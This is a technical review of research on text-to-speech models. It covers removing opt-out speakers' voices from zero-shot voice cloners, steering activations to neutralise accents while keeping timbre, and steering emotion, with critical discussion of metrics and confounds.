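Leaving a person out of the training data barely reduces a model's ability to imitate their voice. When Kim and colleagues trained VoiceBox from scratch without ten opt-out speakers, the similarity of its output to those speakers' voices fell only from 0.708 to 0.687. VoiceBox is a zero-shot system, which means it can imitate a voice from a clip without having trained on that speaker, so it has to be trained to disregard clips of particular people.

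Sample-guided unlearning (SGU) appends a retain speaker's recording to an opt-out speaker's, blanks out the retain speaker's part and trains the model to fill the gap. The model learns to continue the opt-out speaker's clip in someone else's voice. The gap has to cover the retain speaker's entire recording, because a gap in the middle would teach the model to jump between two people's tempos. The model therefore has context on only one side of the gap.

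Teacher-guided unlearning (TGU) avoids the join:

1. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, receives only the text. With no clip to imitate, it speaks in a voice that depends on the random starting noise.
2. The model in training receives the same text and the opt-out speaker's clip, and learns to produce the teacher's speech.
3. Ordinary training on retain speakers continues alongside, to preserve their voices.

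The total loss is 0.2·L_retain + 0.8·L_opt-out. Both terms are the usual flow-matching loss (the squared error of the predicted velocity) and differ only in the speech the model has to reproduce. Kim and colleagues chose random voices because someone could reverse a fixed disguise, such as a constant change of pitch.

This worked well on VoiceBox. Listeners rated the output's similarity to opt-out speakers at 1.28 out of 5, down from 4.44, and WER barely changed. Sound quality for opt-out speakers fell by 0.45 points on a scale from −3 to 3.

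Most of the training seems to have gone into restoring the model's ability to copy retain speakers. Similarity to opt-out speakers dropped within the first tenth of the 145,000 steps, but similarity to retain speakers dropped too, and the remaining steps mostly restored it. So the weights that copy one voice also help to copy others, and separating the voices is possible but slow. SGU never fully recovered, ending at 0.523 for retain speakers, compared with 0.649 for the original model. For retain speakers who sounded like someone on the opt-out list, SGU scored 0.411, while TGU scored 0.622, close to the original model's 0.637.

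TGU doesn't separate a voice from the speaker's mood or accent. The teacher's speech shares only the words and their timing with the request, so the model learns to ignore everything else in the clip. Kim and colleagues did not measure emotion. Keeping the mood would require a training target with the same performance in a different voice. A voice converter could supply one, but the model would also learn to remove anything else the converter removed.

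### Measuring randomness

Kim and colleagues also introduced a randomness score, spk-ZRF. For each test sentence, they take the speaker embedding of the unlearned model's output and that of the original model's output from text alone. They turn each embedding into a probability distribution, measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two, which is 0 for identical distributions, and average over the test set:

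spk-ZRF = 1 − average(JSD)

A score near 1 should mean that the voices are about as random as those the original model produces without a clip. In practice the scores span a narrow range. The original VoiceBox scores 0.846 on the opt-out speakers even though it clones them well, and TGU scores 0.871.

The score also doesn't measure variety. Suppose the embeddings of random voices have a variance of 1. The squared distance between two independent random voices then averages 2, but the squared distance between the average voice and a random one averages only 1. JSD behaves much like squared distance when differences are small, so a model that always used the average voice would probably score better than one that used random voices, unless both runs start from the same noise. Comparing the unlearned model's outputs with one another would test variety more directly.

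### Weaker results on F5-TTS

Lee, Shin and Lee rebuilt both methods on F5-TTS as baselines for TruS, with much worse results. TGU left similarity at 0.510 for opt-out speakers and 0.549 for retain speakers, so it weakened voice cloning for everyone and hardly distinguished the two groups. SGU reduced similarity to 0.106 for opt-out speakers, but also to 0.290 for retain speakers, for whom it should have stayed at 0.678.

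It's unclear how much of this is due to the methods themselves. Researchers often tune a baseline less carefully than their own method, and F5-TTS may produce less suitable speech from text alone. But TGU's good results come from VoiceBox and may not carry over to other models.

### What happens without a replacement voice

Kim and colleagues also tested a method that trains the model to differ as much as possible from the original on opt-out speakers' clips, and as little as possible on everyone else's. Similarity fell to 0.179, almost as low as with TGU, but WER for opt-out speakers rose to 47.2 per cent. The model had apparently learned to produce noise when given their clips. Kim and colleagues attribute this to entanglement between voice and words.

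Entanglement can't be the whole explanation, because TGU reached a slightly lower similarity on the same network while keeping the words intact. The objective probably matters more, because "as different as possible" sets no limit, and noise differs from the original speech more than another human voice does.

In a similar case from speech recognition, *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove the traces of five speakers from a recogniser while keeping its ability to transcribe them. Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training, raised the word error rate for those five from 8.9 to 99.6 per cent. For the other speakers in the training data, the rate stayed at about 7 per cent.

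Ok and colleagues' own method pushes each speaker's embedding away from its old average, and pushes less as the cosine similarity between the two falls. It gave a WER of 9.55 per cent for the five speakers. A probe that guesses whether a speaker was in the training data scored 52.6 per cent, almost the same as for a model never trained on those speakers. Both methods acted on the same speaker embedding, so the gap in WER between 99.6 and 9.55 per cent comes from the loss, not from where in the network it is applied.

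### Poisoning a voice in StyleTTS2

Lertpetchpun and colleagues train a model toward a replacement voice and away from the old one. They call the task Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning and test it on StyleTTS2, in which one module produces a style vector z that controls how the speech sounds. They retrain only that module. In half of the training examples, it receives a clip of an opt-out speaker and is trained to output the style of a randomly chosen retain speaker. Their adaptation of TGU takes this target style from a teacher model, while encoder-guided poisoning (EGP) computes it from a real recording.

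An optional triplet loss adds the push:

L = ‖z − z_target‖² + max(0, ‖z − z_target‖² − ‖z − z_opt-out‖² + 0.3)

The added term is zero only when z is closer to the target than to the opt-out speaker's style, by a margin of 0.3 in squared distance. The table compares EGP with and without it, for speakers who were in the original training data (seen) and speakers who weren't:

| Opt-out speakers | Triplet loss | SIM, opt-out | SIM, retain | WER, opt-out (%) | AUC |
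|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 seen | No | 0.77 | 0.88 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
| 1 seen | Yes | 0.48 | 0.87 | 7.86 | 0.95 |
| 15 seen | No | 0.74 | 0.87 | 2.85 | 0.77 |
| 15 seen | Yes | 0.71 | 0.85 | 3.94 | 0.76 |
| 100 seen | No | 0.81 | 0.83 | 2.91 | 0.57 |
| 100 seen | Yes | 0.72 | 0.78 | 5.25 | 0.64 |
| 1 unseen | No | 0.71 | 0.88 | 2.79 | 0.88 |
| 1 unseen | Yes | 0.44 | 0.87 | 9.15 | 0.99 |
| 15 unseen | No | 0.74 | 0.88 | 2.83 | 0.78 |
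| 15 unseen | Yes | 0.65 | 0.85 | 18.17 | 0.81 |

Before retraining, similarity to the single seen speaker was 0.88 and WER was 2.72 per cent. The adapted TGU lowered similarity to 0.77, less than halfway to the 0.63 measured for a different person's clip. This is a second system on which TGU does much worse than on VoiceBox.

With the triplet loss, similarity to that speaker fell to 0.48, but WER almost tripled. Lertpetchpun and colleagues conjecture that the push moves style vectors outside the range of natural voices, so the decoder receives inputs unlike any it trained on. This is plausible because StyleTTS2's text-processing parts did not change, so the damage must come through the style vector. A score of 0.48 is also well below what an ordinary stranger gets.

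The formula itself can cause overshooting. If the opt-out speaker's style is at 0 on a line and the target is at 0.4, an output exactly on the target has a gap of only 0.16 in squared distance, so a penalty of 0.14 remains. The total loss is lowest at 0.575, which is past the target. This happens only when the two styles are close together, and Lertpetchpun and colleagues don't report how often they are.

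Low similarity doesn't reliably indicate this kind of damage, though. For 15 unseen speakers, similarity was 0.65, about what a stranger would get, but WER was still 18.17 per cent. Measuring the distance from each style vector to the nearest one from a real recording would be a more direct check. The same check would suit steering, which can also overshoot.

### Forgetting many voices at once

Poisoning works less well as the opt-out list grows. With the triplet loss, AUC falls from 0.95 for one seen speaker to 0.76 for 15 and 0.64 for 100, and similarity for retain speakers drops to 0.78. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suggest that this happens because, when many opt-out speakers occupy overlapping regions, pushing a style vector away from one moves it towards another.

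Lertpetchpun and colleagues introduce Forget Set Similarity (FSSIM) to look for this. It compares speech the model generated from one opt-out speaker's clip with the average embedding of every other opt-out speaker. Avg-FSSIM is the mean of these similarities, and Max-FSSIM is the highest. With the triplet loss, Max-FSSIM is 0.91 for both 15 and 100 seen speakers, which they interpret as a serious leak of identity.

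But the original model scores 0.91 and 0.94 on the same tests, and so does a system that always swaps in a retain speaker's clip. Most of the score therefore seems to reflect how similarly this embedding network represents strangers' voices. The rise from 0.91 to 0.94 is also weak evidence of crowding, because the best match among 99 people is usually closer than the best among 14.

The fall in AUC is better evidence for crowding, but less training on each speaker is a simpler explanation. Training lasted 60,000 steps regardless of the number of opt-out speakers, so each of the 100 appeared about a hundredth as often as the single speaker did. Training for longer on the large group would help separate these explanations.

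### Forgotten voices that come back

A real service would receive requests one at a time, and TGU handles this badly. Kim, Kang and colleagues removed speakers from VoiceBox in sequence, deleting each person's recordings afterwards:

| Method | Measure | After request 1 | After request 2 | After request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGU | SIM, first speaker removed | 0.164 | 0.612 | 0.603 |
| TGU | SIM, retain speakers | 0.624 | 0.563 | 0.582 |
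| SGU | SIM, first speaker removed | 0.165 | 0.178 | 0.233 |
| SGU | SIM, retain speakers | 0.479 | 0.348 | 0.315 |
| CORTIS | SIM, first speaker removed | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.172 |
| CORTIS | SIM, retain speakers | 0.602 | 0.553 | 0.557 |

Under TGU, removing a second speaker brought back most of the first speaker's voice. Training on retain speakers reinforces the model's general ability to copy whatever voice is in the clip, and nothing in the new data marks the first speaker as an exception. Penalising large weight changes didn't help, since the first speaker's similarity still reached 0.638 by the third removal request.

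Image classifiers have the same problem. In *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, Park, Shin and Woo (2026) removed classes of pictures in three rounds. After one round of gradient reversal, a classifier still recognised 16 per cent of the removed pictures. After the next round, it recognised 69 per cent of the same pictures.

CORTIS, Kim, Kang and colleagues' solution, builds on TGU and restricts which weights can change and in what direction. It first estimates each weight's Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the loss reacts to a small change in that weight, and computes:

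saliency = F_new / max(F_retain, F_earlier speakers)

Retraining can change only the 30 per cent of weights with the highest saliency, which are those that matter for the new request but relatively little for retain speakers or earlier requests. The selections for different speakers shared between 5 and 20 per cent of their combined weights. Two random selections of that size would share about 18 per cent, so some pairs overlapped much less than chance would predict, while others overlapped about as much.

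CORTIS also records the main directions of the gradients during each earlier request, as the columns of a matrix U. After every training step it removes the part of the weight change δ that lies along them:

δ ← δ − UUᵀδ

This is projection removal at strength 1, applied to weight changes instead of activations. After the third request, the first two speakers' scores were 0.172 and 0.148 with it, but had gone back up to 0.334 and 0.397 without it.

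After five requests, similarity for all five forgotten speakers was still below 0.18. Similarity for retain speakers had fallen from 0.649 to 0.527, still above the minimum of 0.46 that Kim, Kang and colleagues require. If it kept falling as it did between the second and fifth requests, it would reach that minimum after about eight more requests. Five requests are too few for a reliable forecast, but a public service might receive thousands.

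The five speakers also had very different voices, with similarities between −0.12 and 0.23, so the experiment provides little evidence about crowding. CORTIS doesn't need the old recordings, but it stores Fisher values and gradient directions derived from them. Kim, Kang and colleagues reject a rival method partly because its stored checkpoints reveal speaker-specific directions, and the same objection may apply to CORTIS.

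### Cost and coverage

CORTIS takes about 3.5 hours per request, roughly an eighth of the time TGU takes on the same hardware. Lee, Shin and Lee needed 430 hours for TGU on F5-TTS and 48 hours for SGU, probably in part because TGU's teacher generates a new utterance for every opt-out example.

Both approaches can cover unseen speakers, but retraining needs more audio from them. The opt-out speakers in the VoiceBox experiments had about 20 minutes each, while TruS uses one clip. However, a retrained model doesn't need a separate system to recognise opt-out speakers when requests arrive. For a service that keeps its model private and can identify those speakers reliably, steering takes far fewer resources, and it is the only one of the two designed to keep the mood of the clip. Retraining offers more protection once the weights are public, although it may not stop a determined user.

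## Removing an accent and keeping the voice

A zero-shot system that clones a language learner's voice usually copies their accent too. In *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*, Yang and Hansen use steering to remove the accent and keep the timbre, so they preserve the speaker's voice, which TruS tries to suppress. A learner could then hear an English sentence in their own voice with an American pronunciation.

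The edit changes the accent of most clips, and a speaker-verification system still recognises most of the speakers, but speaker similarity falls. Yang and Hansen attribute part of this drop to the similarity score reacting to accent. Such scores do react to accent, but Yang and Hansen's correction can't separate an accent from the average voice of the four people who have it. It is therefore unclear how much of a speaker's timbre the edit removes, though recordings of more speakers would help a lot in settling this.

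### Building the accent vector

Qwen3-TTS, the system that Yang and Hansen steer, is autoregressive and produces speech in steps of 80 milliseconds. At each step a 28-layer language model predicts one token for the content, and a smaller network adds 15 tokens for acoustic detail. The edit applies to a single layer of the language model, so ten seconds of speech involve only 125 edited activations. The vector comes from four native speakers of American English and four Mandarin-accented speakers, who all read the same sentences:

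1. Give Qwen3-TTS a clip of one speaker, the clip's transcript and a new sentence to say. Each pairing of clip text and new sentence occurs with all eight speakers, so the words cancel out in the comparison between groups.
2. Record each layer's activations while the model generates speech, and average them over the utterance. The main version uses 4,000 utterances.
3. Subtract the native speakers' average from the accented speakers' average. This gives a steering vector v for each layer.
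4. When a user supplies an accented clip, replace each activation a at the chosen layer with a′:

a′ = (a − αv) · ‖a‖ / ‖a − αv‖

The first factor is fixed subtraction at strength α, and the fraction rescales the result to the activation's original length. Suppose an activation has 3 units of voice and 4 of accent, giving it a length of 5, and v = (0, 4). Subtraction at α = 1 gives (3, 0), which rescaling turns into (5, 0). This removes the accent but also increases the voice component from 3 to 5. The increase is small if v is short relative to the activation.

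Unlike the TruS vector, v keeps its natural length. Apart from the length correction, the edit at α = 1 therefore moves the average Mandarin-accented activation to the native average. This suits accent because every speaker has one. *PHONOS* (Quamer, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), which trains a converter for Indian-accented English, likewise describes "neutralising" an accent as moving towards a chosen target accent. Projection removal would instead leave the activation at zero along v, which needn't correspond to any accent. The drawback of subtracting a fixed vector is that it will overcorrect a mild accent.

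### Eight speakers with one accent each

Every speaker in the data has only one accent, so v also contains the difference between the two groups' average voices. Subtracting v removes a quarter of each Mandarin speaker's voice and adds a quarter of each American's. All 4,000 utterances come from the same eight people, so adding more sentences from them doesn't reduce this difference. If voices vary independently, this unwanted part of v is typically half as long as the difference between two randomly chosen speakers' voices. With 40 speakers in each group, it would be about a sixth as long as that difference.

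Yang and Hansen try to break the link by disguising the speakers. Before about 70 per cent of the clips go into the model, a program scales the formants (the resonances of the vocal tract, which shape timbre) by a random factor, scales the pitch by another, and applies a random equaliser. Each change is uniform across the clip, so it alters the voice but mostly leaves the pronunciation alone. They tested the effect on the larger of their two models, which has 1.7 billion parameters, steering at layer 15:

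| Utterances used for v | Disguised voices | Classified as US-accented (%) | SIM | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Yes | 88.74 | 0.76 | 2.24 |
| 4,000 | No | 93.41 | 0.75 | 2.49 |
| 1,000 | Yes | 87.42 | 0.77 | 2.42 |
| 1,000 | No | 93.61 | 0.74 | 2.24 |
| 40 | Yes | 93.19 | 0.73 | 2.14 |
| 40 | No | 95.60 | 0.70 | 2.46 |

Disguising the voices raises similarity by 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers the share of clips classified as American by 2 to 6 percentage points. Yang and Hansen conclude that the vector now contains less speaker information. But a vector that was merely shorter would have the same two effects, since a weaker edit removes less of everything. Across the table, the vectors that remove more accent also tend to reduce similarity more. One could separate the two explanations by adjusting α until the disguised and undisguised vectors remove the same amount of accent, then comparing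 similarity.

One reason to expect only a small benefit is that the steering vector is a difference of averages, and random changes tend to average out. If the program shifts a 200 Hz voice down to 160 Hz as often as up to 250 Hz, the speaker's typical pitch is still about 200 Hz. These disguises remove a group's average voice only to the extent that the network responds to them unevenly.

Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, deal with the confound differently. They steer an audio language model to help it transcribe accented speech. To find out which layers respond to accent, they measure the effect of a vector between an accented and a standard speaker, then subtract the effect of a vector between two speakers who share an accent, since that effect must come from other differences between the speakers. They also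 test steering only on speakers whose recordings were not used to make the vector.

A similar control would work for Qwen3-TTS. It would steer with a vector that contrasts two of the American speakers with the other two, scaled to match the expected voice difference between groups of four. Both pairs have the same accent, so any fall in similarity would come from changing the voice.

### What the edit changes

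The main test uses new sentences from the same four Mandarin-accented speakers, with steering at layer 15 and α = 1:

| Model | Steering | Classified as US-accented (%) | Classified as Mandarin-accented (%) | SIM | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Off | 0.00 | 82.14 | 0.85 | 3.98 |
| 0.6B | On | 97.33 | 1.78 | 0.73 | 2.64 |
| 1.7B | Off | 1.10 | 83.89 | 0.84 | 3.40 |
| 1.7B | On | 88.74 | 9.49 | 0.76 | 2.24 |

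The smaller model (0.6 billion parameters) loses more of the accent and more of the similarity to the original voice. In the larger model, steering hardly changes predicted naturalness, which goes from 3.33 to 3.32.

WER falls in both. With clips of native speakers, the 1.7B model has a WER of 0.97 per cent, so steering closes about half of the gap between accented and native clips. Removing accent information from a speech recogniser doesn't have this benefit. In *ACES*, Parekh (2026) found eight directions in a recogniser that distinguish seven English accents and removed half of each activation's component along them. Average WER rose slightly, from 32.7 to 33.0 per cent, which Parekh attributes to overlap between the cues for accents and those for speech sounds. A recogniser may need those cues to transcribe speech, whereas steering Qwen3-TTS replaces one pronunciation with another that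 is easier to transcribe.

The accent percentages need some caution because the classifier was trained to recognize its seven accents on the same two collections of recordings used to compute the steering vector, with only four speakers per accent. It may therefore classify a voice as American because it resembles the four American speakers. If so, any timbre captured in v would make accent removal look more successful.

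Yang and Hansen also tested the 1.7B model on unfamiliar speakers. As references, they used clips from 100 adult recordings in Speechocean762, a collection of English speech by 250 Mandarin speakers of widely varying proficiency. Steering raised the share of outputs classified as American from 0 to 48.91 per cent. But the classifier had labelled only 3.09 per cent of the unsteered outputs as Mandarin-accented and the rest as one of the five other accents. It evidently doesn't recognise these speakers' accents, so the rise in American labels is hard to interpret.

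WER is better evidence here. It fell from 56.41 to 32.43 per cent, so the vector is useful for speakers it wasn't built from, although a recogniser still gets about one word in three wrong. Steering also increased failed generations from 3 in 100 to 8 in 100. In these, the model gets stuck and never stops. The accent percentages match counts that leave out the failures. Even if WER leaves them out too, five more missing clips are unlikely to explain a fall of 24 points.

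Similarity fell by 0.04 for these speakers, half as much as for the four speakers in the main test. This could be because v contains part of those four people's voices, or because the accent changed less for these speakers.

### Layers and strength

Yang and Hansen steered seven of the 28 layers, one at a time. The middle layers, 15 and 20, gave the best balance between reducing the accent and keeping the voice. Steering early or late layers kept the voice more similar but changed the accent less, and it could also make the speech less natural and less intelligible. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in their model's 32-layer audio encoder, where steering layers 15 to 19 reduced recognition errors most reliably and steering the last layer increased them sharply. They suggest that steering late leaves too few layers to absorb the change.

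Doubling the strength to α = 2 removed more of the Mandarin accent overall, but similarity dropped much further. In the early layers, many more generations failed.

This kind of over-steering is likely because of how the edit works. Setting α = 1 moves the average accented activation to the native average, and α = 2 moves it the same distance again past that average, where there may be no natural speech. Doubling α also doubles the unwanted voice difference that v adds. Since 89 per cent of clips are already classified as American at α = 1, little accent is left to remove, and the extra steering mostly changes other things.

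### What listeners heard

Thirteen listeners rated 20 triplets, each with a reference clip, an unsteered output and a steered one. They scored the steered speech clearly higher for movement towards an American accent. It scored modestly lower than the unsteered speech for similarity of timbre, but still above 4.1 out of 5. Both kinds of output scored higher for naturalness than the real recordings.

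The timbre rating may understate how well the timbre survived, because listeners have trouble ignoring accent. When Zhong, Ross and colleagues (*Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, 2026) asked 47 listeners from Scotland and Australia to rate speaker and accent separately, the two ratings still had a rank correlation of 0.71. The correlation was 0.57 for 40 clips from a converter that largely keeps the accent but distorts the timbre, which suggests that the two judgements influence each other even when only one attribute has changed much.

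Das, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Effect of Voice Quality and Accent on Talker Similarity*, estimated that voice quality affected listeners' similarity ratings five times as much as a non-native accent did. A change of accent alone might therefore cause a modest fall in the timbre rating.

To someone who knows the speaker, though, the accent may matter more. Zhong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people distinguished real recordings of themselves from synthetic copies with 87 per cent accuracy, relying mainly on accent and prosody. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial systems to clone the voices of 20 heavily accented and 20 standard Mandarin speakers. The 67 listeners found that the accented speakers' clones resembled the originals less than the standard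 speakers' clones did, but were much easier to understand than the originals. The systems had probably weakened the accents, although the experiment did not measure this directly.

Yang and Hansen avoid this overlap between accent and identity by trying to preserve only the timbre, but a language learner might still feel that the voice is no longer quite theirs.

### Do speaker scores react to accent?

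Yang and Hansen want SIM to measure timbre, and a score that also changes with accent would exaggerate the damage to it. A person's speaker embeddings can change with their emotion, and Yang and Hansen suspect that accent has a similar effect.

Other experiments support this, though the size of the effect varies. In Quamer and colleagues' converter, a decoder turns pronunciation tokens and a speaker embedding back into sound. Similarity to the original speaker was 0.86 when the system only reconstructed the speech, and 0.72 when it replaced the tokens with American-sounding ones but kept the same speaker embedding.

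*FROST-EMA* (Hopponen, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2025) recorded Finnish and Russian speakers in their native language, with and without a put-on foreign accent, so the recordings differ in little besides accent. With ECAPA-TDNN, the embedding network used for the TruS scores, the put-on accent raised the equal error rate from 5.17 to 6.50 per cent for women and from 3.33 to 3.60 per cent for men. These effects are small, but the error rate doesn't measure how far the similarity scores moved.

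A change of language gives a rough idea of how much a change of accent alone would lower speaker similarity. *Human-like cross-language generalisation in deep neural speaker embeddings and its acoustic foundations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 embedding networks on ten women who speak both Cantonese and English. The gap between same-speaker and different-speaker scores was 0.19 to 0.21 within one language and 0.16 across the two, so switching languages shrank it by roughly a fifth. Steering lowered ECAPA similarity in the 1.7B model from 0.70 to 0.52. That drop is 26 per cent of the same-speaker/different-speaker gap if different speakers score zero, and more if they score above zero. The comparison is loose because the clips in the bilingual test were very short, but it suggests that steering changes the voice more than a change of accent would.

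### Removing accent from the score

Yang and Hansen estimate the effect of accent more directly by removing it from the speaker embeddings. They take 28 speakers, four for each of seven accents, and average the embeddings for each accent. Subtracting the overall average leaves seven differences that add up to zero and so cover only six independent directions. With those directions as the columns of a matrix V, the corrected embedding is:

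e′ = e − VVᵀe

This is projection removal at strength 1, with six directions instead of one. It changes only how the speech is scored.

They then set an acceptance threshold for each embedding network at its equal error rate, separately before and after the correction. For the 1.7B model, the results are:

| Speaker embedding | SIM, unsteered → steered | Corrected SIM, unsteered → steered | Steered clips accepted as the speaker (%) | Accepted after correction (%) |
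|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblyzer | 0.84 → 0.76 | 0.84 → 0.78 | 84.34 | 99.13 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.70 → 0.52 | 0.63 → 0.50 | 88.12 | 95.42 |

The correction reduces the drop in similarity from 0.08 to 0.06 with Resemblyzer and from 0.18 to 0.13 with ECAPA, about a quarter in each case. Because the scores are rounded to two decimal places, the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to over 40 per cent for Resemblyzer, and between 18 and 37 per cent for ECAPA.

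Taken at face value, this means about three-quarters of the fall has some other cause. Yang and Hansen noticed local changes in pitch and prosody when they listened to the steered speech, and these may account for some of that portion. The rest could be a real change in timbre.

Acceptance rates are much higher after the correction, partly because the threshold is lower. With ECAPA, the steered clips score slightly lower than before (0.50 instead of 0.52), yet the system accepts more of them. The threshold depends on the similarity scores between different speakers with the same accent. The correction removes what those speakers have in common, so their scores drop and the threshold can fall. This is a reasonable way to calibrate a verifier, but the higher acceptance rate doesn't mean that the steered voice is closer to the original than it first seemed.

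Even so, acceptance rates of 95 to 99 per cent are good evidence that the speaker remains recognisable. At the corrected thresholds, ECAPA would accept a stranger with the same accent about 0.5 per cent of the time, and Resemblyzer about 3.6 per cent. The smaller model does less well, with ECAPA rejecting about one in eight of its steered clips even after the correction. A clip can also pass verification when its timbre has changed noticeably, so passing does not show that the timbre is intact.

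### When the accent average contains a voice

The correction has the same weakness as the steering vector, because each accent average comes from only four people and so includes their average timbre. The 28 speakers include the eight used to compute v. If steering moves a voice from the average of the four Mandarin speakers towards the average of the four Americans, the whole shift will be treated as accent in the correction, including any change in timbre.

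This problem could be large enough to produce the entire result. Among 28 speakers there are 27 independent differences, and the correction removes six of them. Even if the embeddings contained no accent information and the groups were random, the correction would remove at least 6/27, or 22 per cent, of the variation between speakers. That is close to the quarter that Yang and Hansen attribute to accent. Given the evidence from other experiments, some of that quarter must be accent, but their result doesn't show how much.

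One could check this by shuffling the accent labels among the speakers and repeating the correction. Parekh ran a similar control for a different test, which used the accent directions to attack the recogniser. Attacks along the true directions did more damage than attacks along random ones, but this advantage disappeared when the directions came from shuffled labels.

Yang and Hansen test whether the corrected embeddings still distinguish speakers. The ECAPA embeddings do so slightly better than before, with the equal error rate falling from 0.75 to 0.48 per cent. But the test compares only speakers with the same accent, while the correction mainly removes differences between accent groups. Losing a group's average timbre would therefore barely affect the result.

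The result of another check looks suspiciously good. A probe trained to identify the accent from uncorrected embeddings had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy, here averaged over the accents) of 29 to 40 per cent, depending on the network. After the correction, it scored 0.00 for both Resemblyzer and ECAPA, which means it was wrong every time. Random guessing among seven accents would score about 14 per cent.

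The likely reason is that the correction used all four speakers of each accent, while the probe was trained on three and tested on the fourth. The correction gives every group the same average. If three speakers of an accent average +1 from that point in some direction, the fourth must be at −3, on the opposite side from where the probe expects that accent. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* describes similar below-chance results in brain imaging, and finds that they disappear when the correction is fitted separately in each round of training and testing. The zero therefore doesn't show that the correction would remove a new speaker's accent.

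The correction also fails on WavLM, one of the three embedding networks, where it raises the equal error rate from 9.73 to 16.55 per cent. Yang and Hansen leave WavLM out of the re-scoring. They suggest that it encodes accent and identity less linearly, so removing directions damages both. Yet WavLM seems to need the correction most, because the probe could detect accent most easily in its embeddings. *Rethinking Discrete Speech Representation Tokens for Accent Generation* (2026) also notes that WavLM's speaker embeddings contain accent information.

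More speakers would improve both the steering vector and the correction. Speechocean762 already has 250 Mandarin speakers, and recordings of native speakers are plentiful. The two groups wouldn't read the same sentences, but differences in wording should average out over enough recordings. The correction could then use people whose recordings weren't used to make the steering vector. Speakers who can speak in two accents would be better still, since a vector built from the same people in both accents would contain much less of anyone's timbre.

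Editing the weights is another option. *Accent Vector* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) retrains a speech synthesiser on native speech in another language and uses the resulting change in its weights to control accent. Scaling the change makes an accent stronger or weaker, and the method needs no recordings of accented English. But the retraining data also come from particular people, so the change could encode their voices too.

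## Changing emotion and keeping the speaker

Several research teams have tried to change the emotion of generated speech while keeping the speaker's voice, whereas TruS tries to change the voice and keep the emotion. Both edits need the generator to represent emotion and identity separately. TruS's emotion test could not show whether F5-TTS does this, because F5-TTS had barely cloned the test speakers' voices.

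In hybrid systems such as CosyVoice2, steering the language-model part changes the emotion while barely reducing speaker similarity, largely because a later part supplies the voice. Steering flow-matching layers, as TruS does, reduces speaker similarity more, though the reduction was small in F5-TTS. Experiments on intonation show that the direction a probe uses to detect an attribute can be nearly useless for changing it.

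### Building an emotion vector

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *EmoSteer-TTS*, steer F5-TTS, CosyVoice2 and a third flow-matching system, E2-TTS. They collected 6,900 clips covering six emotions and neutral speech, and build a vector for each emotion like this:

1. Generate speech from emotional clips and from neutral clips, and stretch or shrink the activations to a common length. The difference between the two averages then has a separate vector for each position in time.
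2. Take the vector from one position, add it throughout a test utterance, and let emotion2vec score how strongly the result expresses the target emotion. Repeat this for every position.
3. Keep the 200 positions with the highest scores and add up their vectors, with more weight on the higher scores.
4. To steer, add the result to the activations in every fifth layer or so, at every flow step, and rescale the activations to their original length.

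The method therefore selects moments in the utterance, not particular neurons. The paper's code shows that the method edits only the frames of the reference clip, and only in the run that includes the clip, two details that are unclear for TruS. Because the edit is confined to that run, F5-TTS's usual guidance triples its effect on the final velocity.

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) steer the language model in *CoCoEmo* and leave the flow-matching part unchanged. In CosyVoice2, they edit the attention outputs of two of the 24 layers. To compute the steering vector, they pair each emotional clip with a neutral clip by the same speaker, using the same text where possible, and subtract the average neutral activation from the average emotional one. Every speaker contributes to both averages, so the constant features of their voices cancel. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control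 in Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses similar matching to find emotion features.

Xie and colleagues took their clips from eleven collections and don't describe matching them by speaker. One collection, ESD, has no recordings of fear or disgust, so the vectors for those emotions may partly reflect differences between groups of speakers.

Matching by speaker still leaves each person's own way of sounding angry in the vector. About 85 per cent of Wang, Tan and colleagues' clips come from the ten English speakers in ESD, and only half of their speakers contribute to the vectors. The acting styles of roughly five people may therefore dominate the result.

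### What the edits cost

*EmoShift* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains the shift instead of averaging activations. For each emotion, it learns a matrix that computes an offset from the current activation, then adds that offset to the output of the language model in CosyVoice, the predecessor of CosyVoice2. The table compares the three methods. The speaker similarity (SIM) scores come from different embedding networks and test sets, so they are comparable only within a row.

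| Method and model | Strength | SIM before → after | WER before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoSteer-TTS on F5-TTS | 2 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 2.14 → 2.79 |
| EmoSteer-TTS on E2-TTS | 2 | 0.64 → 0.59 | 2.71 → 3.28 |
| CoCoEmo on CosyVoice2 | 6 | 0.899 → 0.906 | 4.31 → 5.33 |
| CoCoEmo on IndexTTS2 | 6 | 0.918 → 0.921 | 4.87 → 5.24 |
| EmoShift on CosyVoice | 1 | 0.822 → 0.824 | 7.40 → 7.90 |
| EmoShift on CosyVoice | 3 | 0.822 → 0.815 | 7.40 → 11.60 |

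Steering preserves the speaker's voice well in all of these tests, but it preserves the words less well. At strength 3, EmoShift makes 57 per cent more word errors than unsteered CosyVoice. Emotion2vec recognises the intended emotion in 75.9 per cent of clips at that strength, only slightly more than the 74.3 per cent at strength 1.

The F5-TTS result is the most relevant to TruS because both steer the same network. Emotion similarity rose from 0.055 to 0.275 (averaged over two encoders), and speaker similarity fell by only 0.02. This is encouraging, but TruS has a harder estimation problem because it computes its voice vector from a single clip of the opt-out speaker, while an emotion vector can average over hundreds of clips by many speakers.

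It's also unclear how much a good edit should lower speaker similarity, because a person's speaker embedding changes somewhat when they are really angry. None of the three papers reports the similarity between a speaker's real neutral and angry recordings, though it would be easy to compute from ESD, which contains both. If real anger lowers similarity by 0.05, an edit that doesn't lower it at all may be producing anger that is weaker than the speaker's own or different from it.

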